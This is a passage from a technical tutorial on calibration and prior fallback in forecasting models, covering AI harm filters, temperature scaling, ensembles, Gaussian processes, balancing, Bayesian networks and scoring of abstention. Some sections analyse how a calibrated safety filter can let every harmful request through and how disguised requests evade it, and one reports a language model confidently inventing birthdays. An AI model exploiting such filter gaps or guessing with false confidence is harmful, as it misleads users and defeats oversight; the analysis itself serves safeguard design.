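Caution can also require more data. Some of the cautious neural networks that Delaunoy trained needed a few orders of magnitude more simulations than standard ones to give the true parameters the same density. Simulations can take a lot of computation. In one set from cosmology, 44,100 fairly coarse simulations took more than 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. But caution doesn't always have this drawback. On a subset of these simulations, a less strict version of the cautious method had better coverage than a standard network and also gave the true parameters higher density.

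The more basic objection is that hedging can lead to bad decisions, as D's forecasts did for the outdoor market. This happens when the threshold for acting lies between the hedged forecast and the true probability, which is common in warnings about rare disasters. Suppose that floods have a base rate of 1%, that a town should evacuate if the chance exceeds 10%, and that today's evidence justifies 30%. If the forecaster hedges and says 5%, everyone stays home. With penalties of 0.1 for a needless evacuation and 0.9 for an unexpected flood, staying has an expected loss of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for evacuating. An overconfident forecast of 60% would have led to the right decision.

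Delaunoy treats failing to reject a hypothesis as the safer mistake. Here the hypothesis is "there will be no flood", and failing to reject it is the more dangerous mistake because people may drown. Whether overconfidence or hedging is worse therefore depends on what people do by default and whether they can correct it later.

### When the prior is not cautious

The same problem can occur with a safety filter for an AI system. Suppose that one request in 1,000 leads to harm and the filter blocks any request whose estimated probability of harm is above 1%. If the filter can't interpret a request and falls back on the base rate, it estimates the probability at 0.1% and lets the request through. If it does this for every request, every harmful one gets through, even though the filter's estimates are perfectly calibrated.

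The filter states 0.001, so it fails the test of epistemic caution on any request with a posterior above 0.10. The posteriors must average 0.001 over all requests, so at most 1% of them can be above 0.10. An evaluator who tolerates failures on 1% of requests would therefore pass a filter that never blocks anything. Evaluators of rare harms should measure the share of dangerous cases that the filter misses, rather than the share of all requests on which it fails.

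The overall base rate may also be the wrong prior for requests the filter can't interpret. Failing to interpret a request is evidence that it could be harmful, because people with harmful aims have a reason to disguise what they ask. If the filter can't interpret 2,000 of the 100,000 requests, and 40 of those 2,000 are harmful, it should fall back to 2% for that group, which is high enough to block them.

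Bengio and colleagues propose a safeguard that compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the predicted probability if it withholds the answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. If the predictor knows nothing about the case and gives the base rate both times, the difference is zero, and the safeguard would release the answer unless the threshold was also zero.

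Their defence is that an honest posterior still gives weight to dangerous possibilities. Suppose a request has a 95% chance of an innocent meaning, which carries a 0.1% chance of harm, and a 5% chance of a dangerous meaning, which carries a 40% chance of harm. The probability of harm is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 2.1%, about 20 times the base rate. A predictor that confidently settled on the innocent meaning would state 0.1%. This defence works if the predictor recognizes that a dangerous meaning is possible, but it doesn't help when the predictor can't interpret the request at all.

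### Cautious probabilities and cautious actions

When the filter lacks evidence, it is better for developers to keep its probability calibrated and choose a cautious action than to try to make it safer by having it output 5%. Outputting 5% would block those requests, but the filter's forecasts would no longer be calibrated and would mislead anyone who used them for another purpose.

The threshold for withholding an answer should depend on the losses. If withholding an answer has a loss of 1 and a harmful answer has a loss of 2,000, the system should withhold whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/2,000, or 0.05%. The system would answer a request that the filter recognizes as harmless, which might have a probability of 0.01%. It would withhold an answer when the filter can't interpret the request and assigns it the base rate of 0.1%. The filter can therefore safely fall back on the base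 rate if the threshold is lower, as long as it recognizes most harmless requests and gives them probabilities below the base rate.

The rule for choosing an action also matters. Simeone explains that users who dislike risk can choose the action with the best result they can guarantee with a stated probability, such as 95%. They can also compare actions by their average result in the worst 5% of cases. The table applies these rules to a request with a 0.1% chance of harm, a loss of 10,000 if harm occurs and a loss of 1 for withholding the answer.

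| Rule | Loss from releasing | Loss from withholding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average loss | 10 | 1 | Withhold |
| Smallest loss that 95% of cases stay within | 0 | 1 | Release |
| Smallest average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 200 | 1 | Withhold |

The 95% guarantee ignores anything that happens less than 5% of the time, however terrible. Simeone points out that such a guarantee limits how often things go wrong but not how badly. The average loss over the worst cases does reflect severity, and it can be stricter than the ordinary average. If the loss from harm were 500 instead of 10,000, releasing the answer would have an average loss of 0.5 overall and 10 in the worst 5% of cases, so only the rule based on the worst 5% would withhold it.

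A system can also act cautiously by adding a safety margin for the predictor's likely error before comparing its forecast with a limit, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If the posterior probability of harm must stay below 5% and the predictor is usually within 1 percentage point of the posterior, the system should release an answer only when the forecast is below 4%. The same margin is useless for rare harms. If the limit were 0.1%, no forecast could be low enough, and the system would have to withhold every answer until the predictor became much more precise.

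Withholding a prediction isn't always the cautious choice. A fire alarm that stays silent when the evidence is weak, for example, can leave people inside a burning building. Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to settings where nothing happens if the system stays silent, and say that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Deciding when a model should decline to answer, and how to score it for declining, is separate from deciding what probability it should assign.

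### Choosing a prior

When there is little evidence, the forecast depends mostly on the prior. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about other hospitals and treats every complication rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 2 complications in 2 operations, the posterior mean is 75%, compared with 18% under the Beta(2, 18) prior. After 200 complications in 400 operations, the two posterior means differ by only about 2 percentage points.

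A flat prior is not neutral, because the probabilities it gives depend on the scale on which it is flat. In the feather example, Delaunoy made the prior flat in the logarithm of gravity's strength, between 0.01 and 1,000, which gives a 60% chance that the value is below 10. A prior that is flat in the value itself, over the same range, gives a 1% chance, although either prior could pass for a statement of complete ignorance.

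When records of similar cases exist, the analyst can estimate the prior from them. Its mean is the average rate, and its strength depends on how much the true rates vary between hospitals. For a Beta prior with mean m and variance v,

strength, in number of cases = m(1 − m)/v − 1

If the hospitals' rates average 10% and have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, the prior's strength is about 20 operations, which gives the Beta(2, 18) prior. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the strength falls to 8, and 2 complications in 2 operations give an estimate of 28% instead of 18%. The more hospitals differ from each other, the less their rates help predict a new hospital's rate. The analyst should use the standard deviation of the true rates, because chance makes the observed rates of small hospitals vary more than their true rates do.

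The analyst also has to decide which cases are similar. If the new hospital handles only emergencies, and emergency hospitals average a 30% complication rate, a prior with that mean and the same strength gives an estimate of 36% after 2 complications in 2 operations. Narrower groups are more relevant but have fewer past cases. The analyst can compensate by shrinking the group's average towards the overall one, just as a hospital's rate shrinks towards the group's.

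A general-purpose predictor can't rely on records of similar cases for every question. Bengio and colleagues propose a broad prior over possible explanations of the world that favours those with short descriptions. They require it to give every explanation under consideration some probability, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. They intend the prior to be neutral about which outcomes are desirable, and they leave aside the possibility of someone designing the prior or the dataset to steer the predictor. The length of a description depends on the language used, so choosing a language raises the same problem as choosing a scale.

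### When base rates change

A fallback that was right during training can become wrong in use if the base rate changes. For example, a disease may have affected 10% of patients when developers built a model but affect only 1% now. When the model has no evidence about a patient, it should give a 1% probability of disease, but it will give 10% if it still uses the old prior.

The change also affects forecasts based on good evidence, because they include the old prior too. If the evidence still has the same relationship to the disease, Bayes' rule gives a simple correction:

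new odds = old odds × new prior odds / old prior odds

A forecast of 50% has odds of 1. The prior odds have fallen by a factor of 11, from 1/9 to 1/99, so the corrected odds are 1/11 and the corrected forecast is about 8%.

Simeone distinguishes a change in how common each state of the world is from a change in what people observe in each state. Adjusting the prior corrects only for the first kind of change. It won't repair the forecasts if the disease now causes different symptoms, or if people with harmful aims change how they word their requests, because the same evidence then means something different. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past, so outcomes can become more or less common, but entirely new mechanisms can't appear.

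The correction also requires the new base rate, which is hard to estimate for rare events. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an evaluator who checks 10,000 requests expects to find about 10 harmful ones, but chance alone could easily make the count 6 or 14. A sharp increase would be obvious in a sample that large, but someone would have to check thousands of requests to see it.

Until then, the system can plan for a range of base rates and choose the action with the best worst case, as Simeone describes for changes of this kind. Suppose that the loss from harm is 500, the loss from withholding an answer is 1, and the base rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%. If the filter can't interpret a request, the expected loss from releasing the answer is between 0.5 and 10. The worst case of 10 is greater than the loss from withholding, so the system should withhold the answer. If the base rate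 were known to be 0.1%, the system should release it. A wider range protects against larger changes but makes the system withhold more harmless answers.

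## Building the fallback into a model and checking that it works

All of these plans assume that a model's forecast moves towards the prior when evidence is lacking. Developers can try to ensure this by adjusting a finished model's confidence, combining several models, or training a model that starts from the prior and leaves it only when the data justify it.

### Temperature scaling

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

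q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Developers pick the T that gives the best log score on labelled cases kept out of training. A T above 1 makes the forecasts less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident.

For a yes-or-no event, the method divides the log-odds by the temperature, T. A temperature of 2.12 turns C's forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.80 and 0.20, the same as B's forecasts. D needs a temperature of 0.45.

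Temperature scaling repairs C because C is equally overconfident every day. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that the method assumes one smooth transformation can correct all of a model's miscalibration. Suppose a two-class model gives every top answer a probability of 0.95, and these answers are right 95% of the time on familiar cases but only 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of the labelled cases are unfamiliar, the answers are right 88% of the time overall. The best temperature is then 1.48, which lowers every forecast to 0.88, too low for the familiar cases and far too high for the unfamiliar ones. If all the labelled cases are familiar, the best temperature is 1, which leaves every forecast at 0.95. No temperature can separate the two groups, because the formula uses only the logits, which are the same for both.

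Softening also pulls forecasts towards equal probabilities for all classes, which may be far from the prior. If a disease affects 1% of patients and a model correctly predicts 1% when it has no evidence, a temperature of 2 raises that forecast to 9%.

Fitting the temperature does little for conditions missing from the labelled cases. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that choosing an appropriate temperature for new conditions requires labelled cases from those conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pre-trained models on images of the Earth's surface with increasing amounts of artificial cloud. At the third level of cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before the researchers fitted the temperature on clear images and 0.403 afterwards.

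### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the forecasts of several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. If five networks all output 0.8, so does the ensemble. If they output 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for an unfamiliar case, the ensemble outputs 0.55.

For a quantity such as temperature, averaging the distributions widens the forecast by a definite amount:

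ensemble variance = average variance of the networks + variance of their means

If each network predicts a standard deviation of 2 °C and their means have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the ensemble's standard deviation is √(4 + 9) = 3.6 °C.

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty that corresponds to the log score, splits in a similar way. The ensemble's forecast of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.69. The five networks have an average entropy of 0.46, and the remaining 0.23 comes from their disagreement. Researchers often use this remainder to measure epistemic uncertainty.

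Ensembles raised coverage in the simulation-based inference benchmarks described earlier, but nothing in the method pulls the average towards the prior. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong answer and the ensemble is as confident as its members. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) found that ensembles were confident and wrong far from the training data on an artificial task. In that task, a wave-like pattern continued beyond the data.

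### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process, by contrast, can return to its prior by construction. It treats the unknown values at all possible inputs as jointly normally distributed. The developer chooses a mean for each input and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With one exact observation y, the forecast at another input is

mean = prior mean + ρ × (y − prior mean)

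standard deviation = prior standard deviation × √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs' values. With the most common kernel, ρ = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs in units that the developer chooses.

Suppose afternoon temperatures in the town have a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the model has data from a single day, which reached 25 °C.

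| Distance of today's readings from that day's | Correlation | Forecast mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25.0 °C | 0 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.8 °C | 2.4 °C |
| 1 | 0.61 | 21.1 °C | 4.0 °C |
| 2 | 0.14 | 16.4 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 3 | 0.01 | 15.1 °C | 5.0 °C |

Whether a Gaussian process returns to its prior away from the data depends on its kernel. With a linear kernel, for instance, the mean forecast continues in a straight line indefinitely. The kernel matters for neural networks too, because the output of a trained, infinitely wide network equals the mean forecast of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the network's architecture, as *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) explains. For standard networks with a common type of activation function, some training datasets make the predictions grow without limit away from the data. Adding a single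 layer that rescales the network's internal signals prevents this.

Developers can also replace a network's last layer with a Gaussian process. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that in the cloud experiments, this roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with a similar hit rate, but did not restore calibration. The Gaussian process measures distance between the network's internal features, so it can't help when the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one.

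Distance from the training data is also an imperfect measure of what a model can't know. In Rocha and colleagues' wave task, a model that found the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data alone. Distance-based methods marked those questions as the most uncertain. Falling back on the prior for them would have been safe, but the model would have missed answers it could have worked out.

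### Balancing

Delaunoy first describes balancing, the training penalty mentioned earlier, for neural ratio estimation, where the network tells matched pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones. Let d(θ, x) be the probability the network gives to a pair being matched. When half the training pairs are matched, the ideal output is

d(θ, x) = p(θ, x) / (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x))

and the estimated posterior is the prior multiplied by d/(1 − d). A network that outputs 0.5 for every pair therefore returns the prior.

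A network is balanced if

(average of d over matched pairs) + (average of d over mismatched pairs) = 1

Training minimizes the usual log score plus λ × (the sum − 1)², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the sum equals 1, the network's average output over all pairs is 0.5, the share that are really matched. This is mean calibration, the weakest level of calibration, applied to pairs.

The town example shows why such a weak condition counteracts overconfidence. Here the weather is the parameter and the morning's reading is the data. The two agree 80% of the time when they come from the same day (a matched pair) and half the time when they come from different days (a mismatched pair). The table shows each forecaster's probabilities converted into values of d.

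| Forecaster | d when reading and weather agree | d when they disagree | Sum of the two averages | Penalty at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.615 | 0.286 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.655 | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.565 | 0.412 | 1.023 | 0.05 |

C and D are equally far from the truth, but C's penalty is more than 13 times D's. C assigns so little probability to disagreement that its average output falls well below one half. Among forecasters who treat the two kinds of day symmetrically, only A (the prior) and B (the truth) are balanced.

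Delaunoy proves a more general result. Write d for the ideal output and d̂ for the network's. If the network is balanced, (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)) × d̂ adds up to 1 and is a probability distribution. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(θ, x), which can't be negative, is the average of ln(d/d̂) over matched pairs. It follows that

average of d/d̂ over matched pairs ≥ 1

and the same argument gives

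average of (1 − d)/(1 − d̂) over mismatched pairs ≥ 1.

Roughly, a balanced network tends to be less certain than the ideal one about both kinds of pair. The inequalities hold only on average and don't involve coverage, so they explain the effect but don't guarantee it. C even satisfies the first inequality, with a value of 1.38, and fails only the second, with 0.95.

The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory. Delaunoy compared balanced and ordinary ratio estimation on six benchmarks, training five networks at each of several training-set sizes from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Ordinary networks were often overconfident, as in the earlier tests, but balanced networks were conservative on every benchmark at every size when averaged over the five runs. The balanced networks assigned a lower log density to the true parameters than the ordinary ones did, but the gap shrank as the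 number of simulations grew.

With 1,024 simulations of particle collisions, posteriors were overconfident when the penalty strength λ was small, close to calibrated at about 25, and no different from the prior once λ passed roughly 1,000. Training estimates the penalty from small batches of pairs, and a very large λ magnifies the chance variation between batches until the network's easiest solution is to output 0.5 for every pair. Such a network has perfect coverage, so a developer who tuned λ by coverage alone could miss that it had collapsed to the prior. Delaunoy found 100 a good default and recommends increasing λ only until the posteriors become conservative.

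Delaunoy and colleagues extended balancing to any method that outputs a posterior density q(θ | x), by setting d̂ = q/(q + p), where p is the prior density. Most results were again conservative, but on one artificial problem, with a posterior made of two crescents, every method stayed overconfident with or without the penalty. Networks that model the posterior directly also had trouble satisfying the condition with few simulations, because they have to learn the prior as well. Initializing them close to the prior helped. The penalty requires a density, so methods that only produce samples can't use it.

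### Bayesian neural networks that start at the prior

With only ten simulations, many settings of a network's weights fit the data equally well but give different forecasts for new data. Ordinary training picks one setting. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over the weights, updates it on the data with Bayes' rule, and averages the forecasts of many networks drawn from the updated distribution.

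The prior over the weights determines the model's predictions before training. Developers commonly use independent normal distributions centred on zero. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried several widths for these distributions on one benchmark. None gave a calibrated model before training, and training on a few simulations can't be expected to fix that.

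Their solution is to choose the untrained model's forecast first and then find weights that produce it. They set up a Gaussian process over possible posterior densities f(θ, x), whose mean is the parameters' own prior, p(θ). Before any data arrive, averaging over the process gives

average of f(θ, x) = p(θ)

for every kernel. The untrained model therefore outputs the prior and has exact coverage. Unlike a model fixed at the prior, it can also learn, because the Gaussian process gives some probability to other densities. The researchers then adjust the prior over the weights until the networks it generates resemble draws from the Gaussian process. If the possible ranges of the parameters and data are known, this step needs no simulations.

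Training rewards a good log score and penalizes departures from the weight prior. A factor called "temperature", which is unrelated to temperature scaling, multiplies the penalty. A temperature of 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule, and a temperature of 0.01 makes the penalty a hundred times weaker.

On four benchmarks, the full Bayesian version was conservative or only slightly overconfident with as few as about ten simulations. Its posteriors were wide, while an ordinary network in one example excluded most of the region that later proved important. The table compares the approaches as the number of simulations increases.

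| Method | About 10 simulations | About 1,000 simulations | Many simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Overconfident | Often overconfident | Closer to calibrated, without a guarantee |
| Balanced network | Less reliable than the Bayesian version | Usually conservative, with some information lost | Usually conservative, with little information lost |
| Bayesian network, temperature 1 | Conservative or slightly overconfident, very wide | Mostly conservative, with more information lost | Slowly approaches the ordinary network's posterior |

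The Bayesian network learned faster at a temperature of 0.01 but sometimes excluded plausible values when simulations were scarce. Delaunoy and colleagues used this version in the cosmology problem mentioned earlier to infer the density of matter in the universe and how unevenly it is spread. They trained on up to 1,800 simulations and tested on 200. The Bayesian network was calibrated and informative after a few hundred simulations, although 200 test cases are too few to reveal small errors in coverage. Each forecast also requires running many networks (100 in the benchmark experiments).

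Delaunoy also measured how much the sampled networks' predictions disagreed. With very few simulations they disagreed little, because most of the networks were still close to the prior. Disagreement rose as the networks began to learn and fell again as data accumulated. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that the networks have learned the answer or that they are still close to the prior.

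### What ordinary networks do on unfamiliar inputs

Most networks in use have none of these safeguards. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the forecasts of such networks often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers had long assumed that the networks would behave erratically on these inputs, with high confidence in wrong answers. The constant is the best forecast that can be made without seeing the input, judged by the score used in training. For a classifier trained on the log score, it is the base rate of each class in the training data. For a network that forecasts a quantity with a bell curve, it is the overall mean with a wide spread.

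They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on cases that were altered or came from a different source, such as sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. They measured the average distance between the network's forecasts and the constant, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for probabilities. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the forecasts were to the constant. Networks that forecast a spread gave a larger one on unfamiliar inputs, so the effect was not just a general shrinking of outputs.

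Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signal by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The researchers argue that training makes the matrices respond to the few directions in which familiar signals vary. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. The researchers also argue that the biases alone produce an output close to the best constant, as happened when they set the signal in a late layer to zero. They proved versions of both claims for simplified networks, though the second holds only if the training cases nearest the boundary between classes have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

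Forecasts do not always drift towards the constant. When the researchers altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the internal signals grew and the forecasts moved away from the constant. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but rose as speckled noise increased, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

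The training objective determines how the drift affects users. Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward for each possible action, where naming the right class out of ten earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4 and abstaining earned 0. The best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as its predictions drifted towards these values on noisy images. An ordinary classifier's predictions also drifted towards a constant, but that constant was a list of class probabilities, and the classifier almost never abstained.

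Other networks do the opposite. Rocha and colleagues explain that networks with the popular ReLU activation function divide the input space into regions and follow a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, in each. The outermost regions have no end, so the last line continues forever. A network trained on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3 leaves that range with a slope of about 6 and predicts roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Networks with the GELU activation, common in language models, also ended in straight lines. In 14 of 15 trained networks, the predictions grew without limit in both directions.

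A classifier whose log-odds are linear in its input becomes more confident as the input moves away from the decision boundary. If the log-odds are 0.5x, the stated probability is 0.82 at x = 3, 0.993 at x = 10 and 0.99995 at x = 20. Applying a temperature of 2 only doubles the distance from the boundary at which the classifier reaches each level of confidence.

Rocha and colleagues explain when each pattern occurs. Outputs typically grow without limit in networks that predict a quantity from a few inputs and have no layers to rescale their internal signals. They typically converge to a constant with high-dimensional inputs such as images, and with rescaling layers or a fixed output range. Confining the output does not by itself make a model fall back to the prior, since a probability can still approach 1, as in the log-odds example.

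They add that the constant may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one. Everyone will ignore a forecast of 400 °C from a model with a broken instrument, but they may plan their day around a forecast of 15 °C, the town's long-run average. The danger is greatest when a model outputs only a single number. A forecast of 15 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C at least shows how uncertain the forecast is.

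### Calibration under distribution shift

A model can move towards the prior and still be poorly calibrated. If its average stated confidence falls from 95% to 80% on unfamiliar cases while its hit rate falls from 95% to 50%, its forecasts have moved towards the base rate, but it has become badly overconfident. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes the finding of Ovadia and colleagues (2019) that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even when models keep part of their hit rate. It also cites later work in which larger models and larger pre-training datasets tended to improve both calibration and hit rate. The findings of Kang and colleagues are compatible with those of Ovadia and colleagues, because a model can fall back towards the prior while its calibration gets worse.

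Recent methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a training method that had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption on two standard sets of artificially corrupted images. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested the language model Mistral-7B on data unlike those used to tune it. Temperature scaling left the model overconfident at high stated probabilities, while the paper's own training method brought its forecasts close to the observed frequencies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, none of the three common methods tested fully restored calibration under cloud, and the paper concludes that developers have to plan for shifts instead of correcting for them afterwards.

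Developers can correct for some shifts. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, they can recalibrate on old cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this also requires the old cases to cover every kind of new case. For example, reweighting a town's records can't prepare a model for hurricanes if the town has never recorded one.

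Tests on familiar cases do little to reveal these failures. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that imitates it. Between −π and π the two differ by at most 0.007, so a little noise makes them indistinguishable. At 3π the sine is 0, but the polynomial is about 800. To learn what a model does without evidence, an evaluator has to test it with the evidence removed.

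### Removing evidence step by step

The check works as follows:

1. Choose several ways to weaken the evidence. Train the model on smaller and smaller datasets, hide more and more of its inputs, and test it on cases that differ increasingly from the training data.
2. For each way, set up a series of steps from full evidence to almost none, keeping the base rates fixed where possible.
3. At every step, record the average distance of the forecasts from the prior, their calibration, and their log score.
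4. Compare the log score with that of someone who states the prior every time. The model passes a step if its score is no worse.

The last requirement means the information gain must never be negative. A model with little evidence may fail to help, but it shouldn't do worse than no model. A calibration measure can't replace the log score here, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* likewise ranks the Brier and log scores ahead of ECE.

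Suppose the town's faulty instruments from the earlier example get steadily worse. The table gives the log scores of three models that all match B when the instruments work. The first adjusts its probabilities correctly for how unreliable the instruments are, the second keeps predicting 0.8 and 0.2, and the third predicts 0.5 at any sign of a fault. The prior's log score is 0.693 throughout.

| Wrong reports | Correct forecast after a "wet-looking" report | Adjusts | Never adjusts | Falls back at once |
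|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 15% | 0.71 | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.693 |

The second model fails at 30%, but the problem is visible earlier in its distance from the prior, which stays at 0.193 while the first model's falls from 0.193 to 0.091, 0.029 and 0. The third model passes every step and is perfectly calibrated, but it wastes the evidence that remains at 15% and 30%. An evaluator can find out how much evidence remains by training a new model on the weakened data and using its score as a second comparison.

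Confirming a small failure takes many test cases. When 30% of reports are wrong, the second model scores 0.057 worse than the prior on average, but with 100 test days the 95% margin of error is about 0.13. The margin shrinks to 0.057 at roughly 540 days. When the check involves retraining on small datasets, the evaluator should also repeat the training several times, since a network trained on ten cases depends heavily on which ten are used.

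The way the evaluator hides an input affects what the test measures. Replacing a pressure reading with its average makes the day look normal, and swapping readings between days produces plausible values unrelated to the weather. If a model relies on a reading that looks genuine, that isn't a fault in its fallback. Explicitly marking the reading as missing tests whether the model falls back when its input shows that evidence is absent. Undetectable errors are also worth testing, but those tests measure how much harm a broken instrument could do, and the remedy may be a better instrument.

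Testing a model under one kind of shift isn't enough. The age-estimating network would have looked safe in a test with blurred photographs but unsafe in one with speckled noise. Many tests use artificial corruption, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) argues that calibration methods need closer study under natural shifts, such as images from a different source. The evaluator should report results separately for each kind and level of shift.

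Shifted cases may also have different base rates, and Kang and colleagues warn that distances from the constant are informative only when the test sets have similar label frequencies. A changed base rate also affects the log score. For the disease whose base rate fell from 10% to 1%, a model that falls back perfectly on its training prior gets a log score of 0.127, while someone who knew the new base rate would get 0.056. The training prior is still the fair pass mark, because the model could not have learned the new rate from its training data. The difference of 0.071 comes from the outdated prior, and the earlier correction for a changed base rate removes it.

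## Letting a model decline to answer and scoring it fairly

A model that has to give a single answer can't state the prior when it has no evidence, the way a forecaster can. If someone asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday, the prior is spread over 365 dates, and any one of them is almost certainly wrong. The honest reply is to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

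### The threshold rule

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the model should always guess. The classic source for this rule is C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it.

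Researchers use three versions of the score, which all lead to the same decisions.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | t |
| Rescaled penalty | 1 − t | −t | 0 |

Scores are not comparable across the three versions. At t = 0.9, a model that always abstains scores 0.9 on the second version and 0 on the other two.

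The threshold rule is closely related to the Brier score. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like these. Suppose a model has confidence q in its answer and gives the answer whenever q exceeds t. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On the third scale, the model's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

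q × Y − q²/2 = ½ × [Y − (q − Y)²].

Over many questions, this is half the difference between the model's hit rate when it answers every question and the Brier score of its confidence. Testing a model at many thresholds therefore rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence.

### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, a model answers only some questions. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. "Coverage" can also mean how often an interval contains the true value, which is a different quantity.

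Suppose a calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 0.95 for 40 of them, 0.7 for 30, 0.4 for 20 and 0.1 for 10. The table shows what happens as it answers more of them.

| Answers given | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Risk | Points, penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence 0.95 | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
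| 0.7 and above | 70% | 59 | 11 | 16% | 59 | 48 | 26 | −40 |
| 0.4 and above | 90% | 67 | 23 | 26% | 67 | 44 | −2 | −140 |
| All | 100% | 68 | 32 | 32% | 68 | 36 | −28 | −220 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Its shape depends on discrimination, because only the order of the confidences determines which questions the model answers first. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.68 and was right 68% of the time would be calibrated, but its risk would be about 32% at any coverage.

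Calibration determines where on the curve the model stops answering. If its confidences in the four groups were instead 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its curve would be the same, but at a threshold of 0.75 it would answer 90 questions rather than 40 and score −2 rather than 32.

A model that always abstains makes no errors and is useless. Its score of 0 is the pass mark for any other policy, much as the prior's log score is for a probabilistic forecast. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write the average score on the third scale as

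coverage × (1 − risk − t),

so a model beats constant abstention only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds t.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer has some chance of being correct and abstaining always scores 0. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays gets one right and 364 wrong on average, which still scores higher than abstaining every time.

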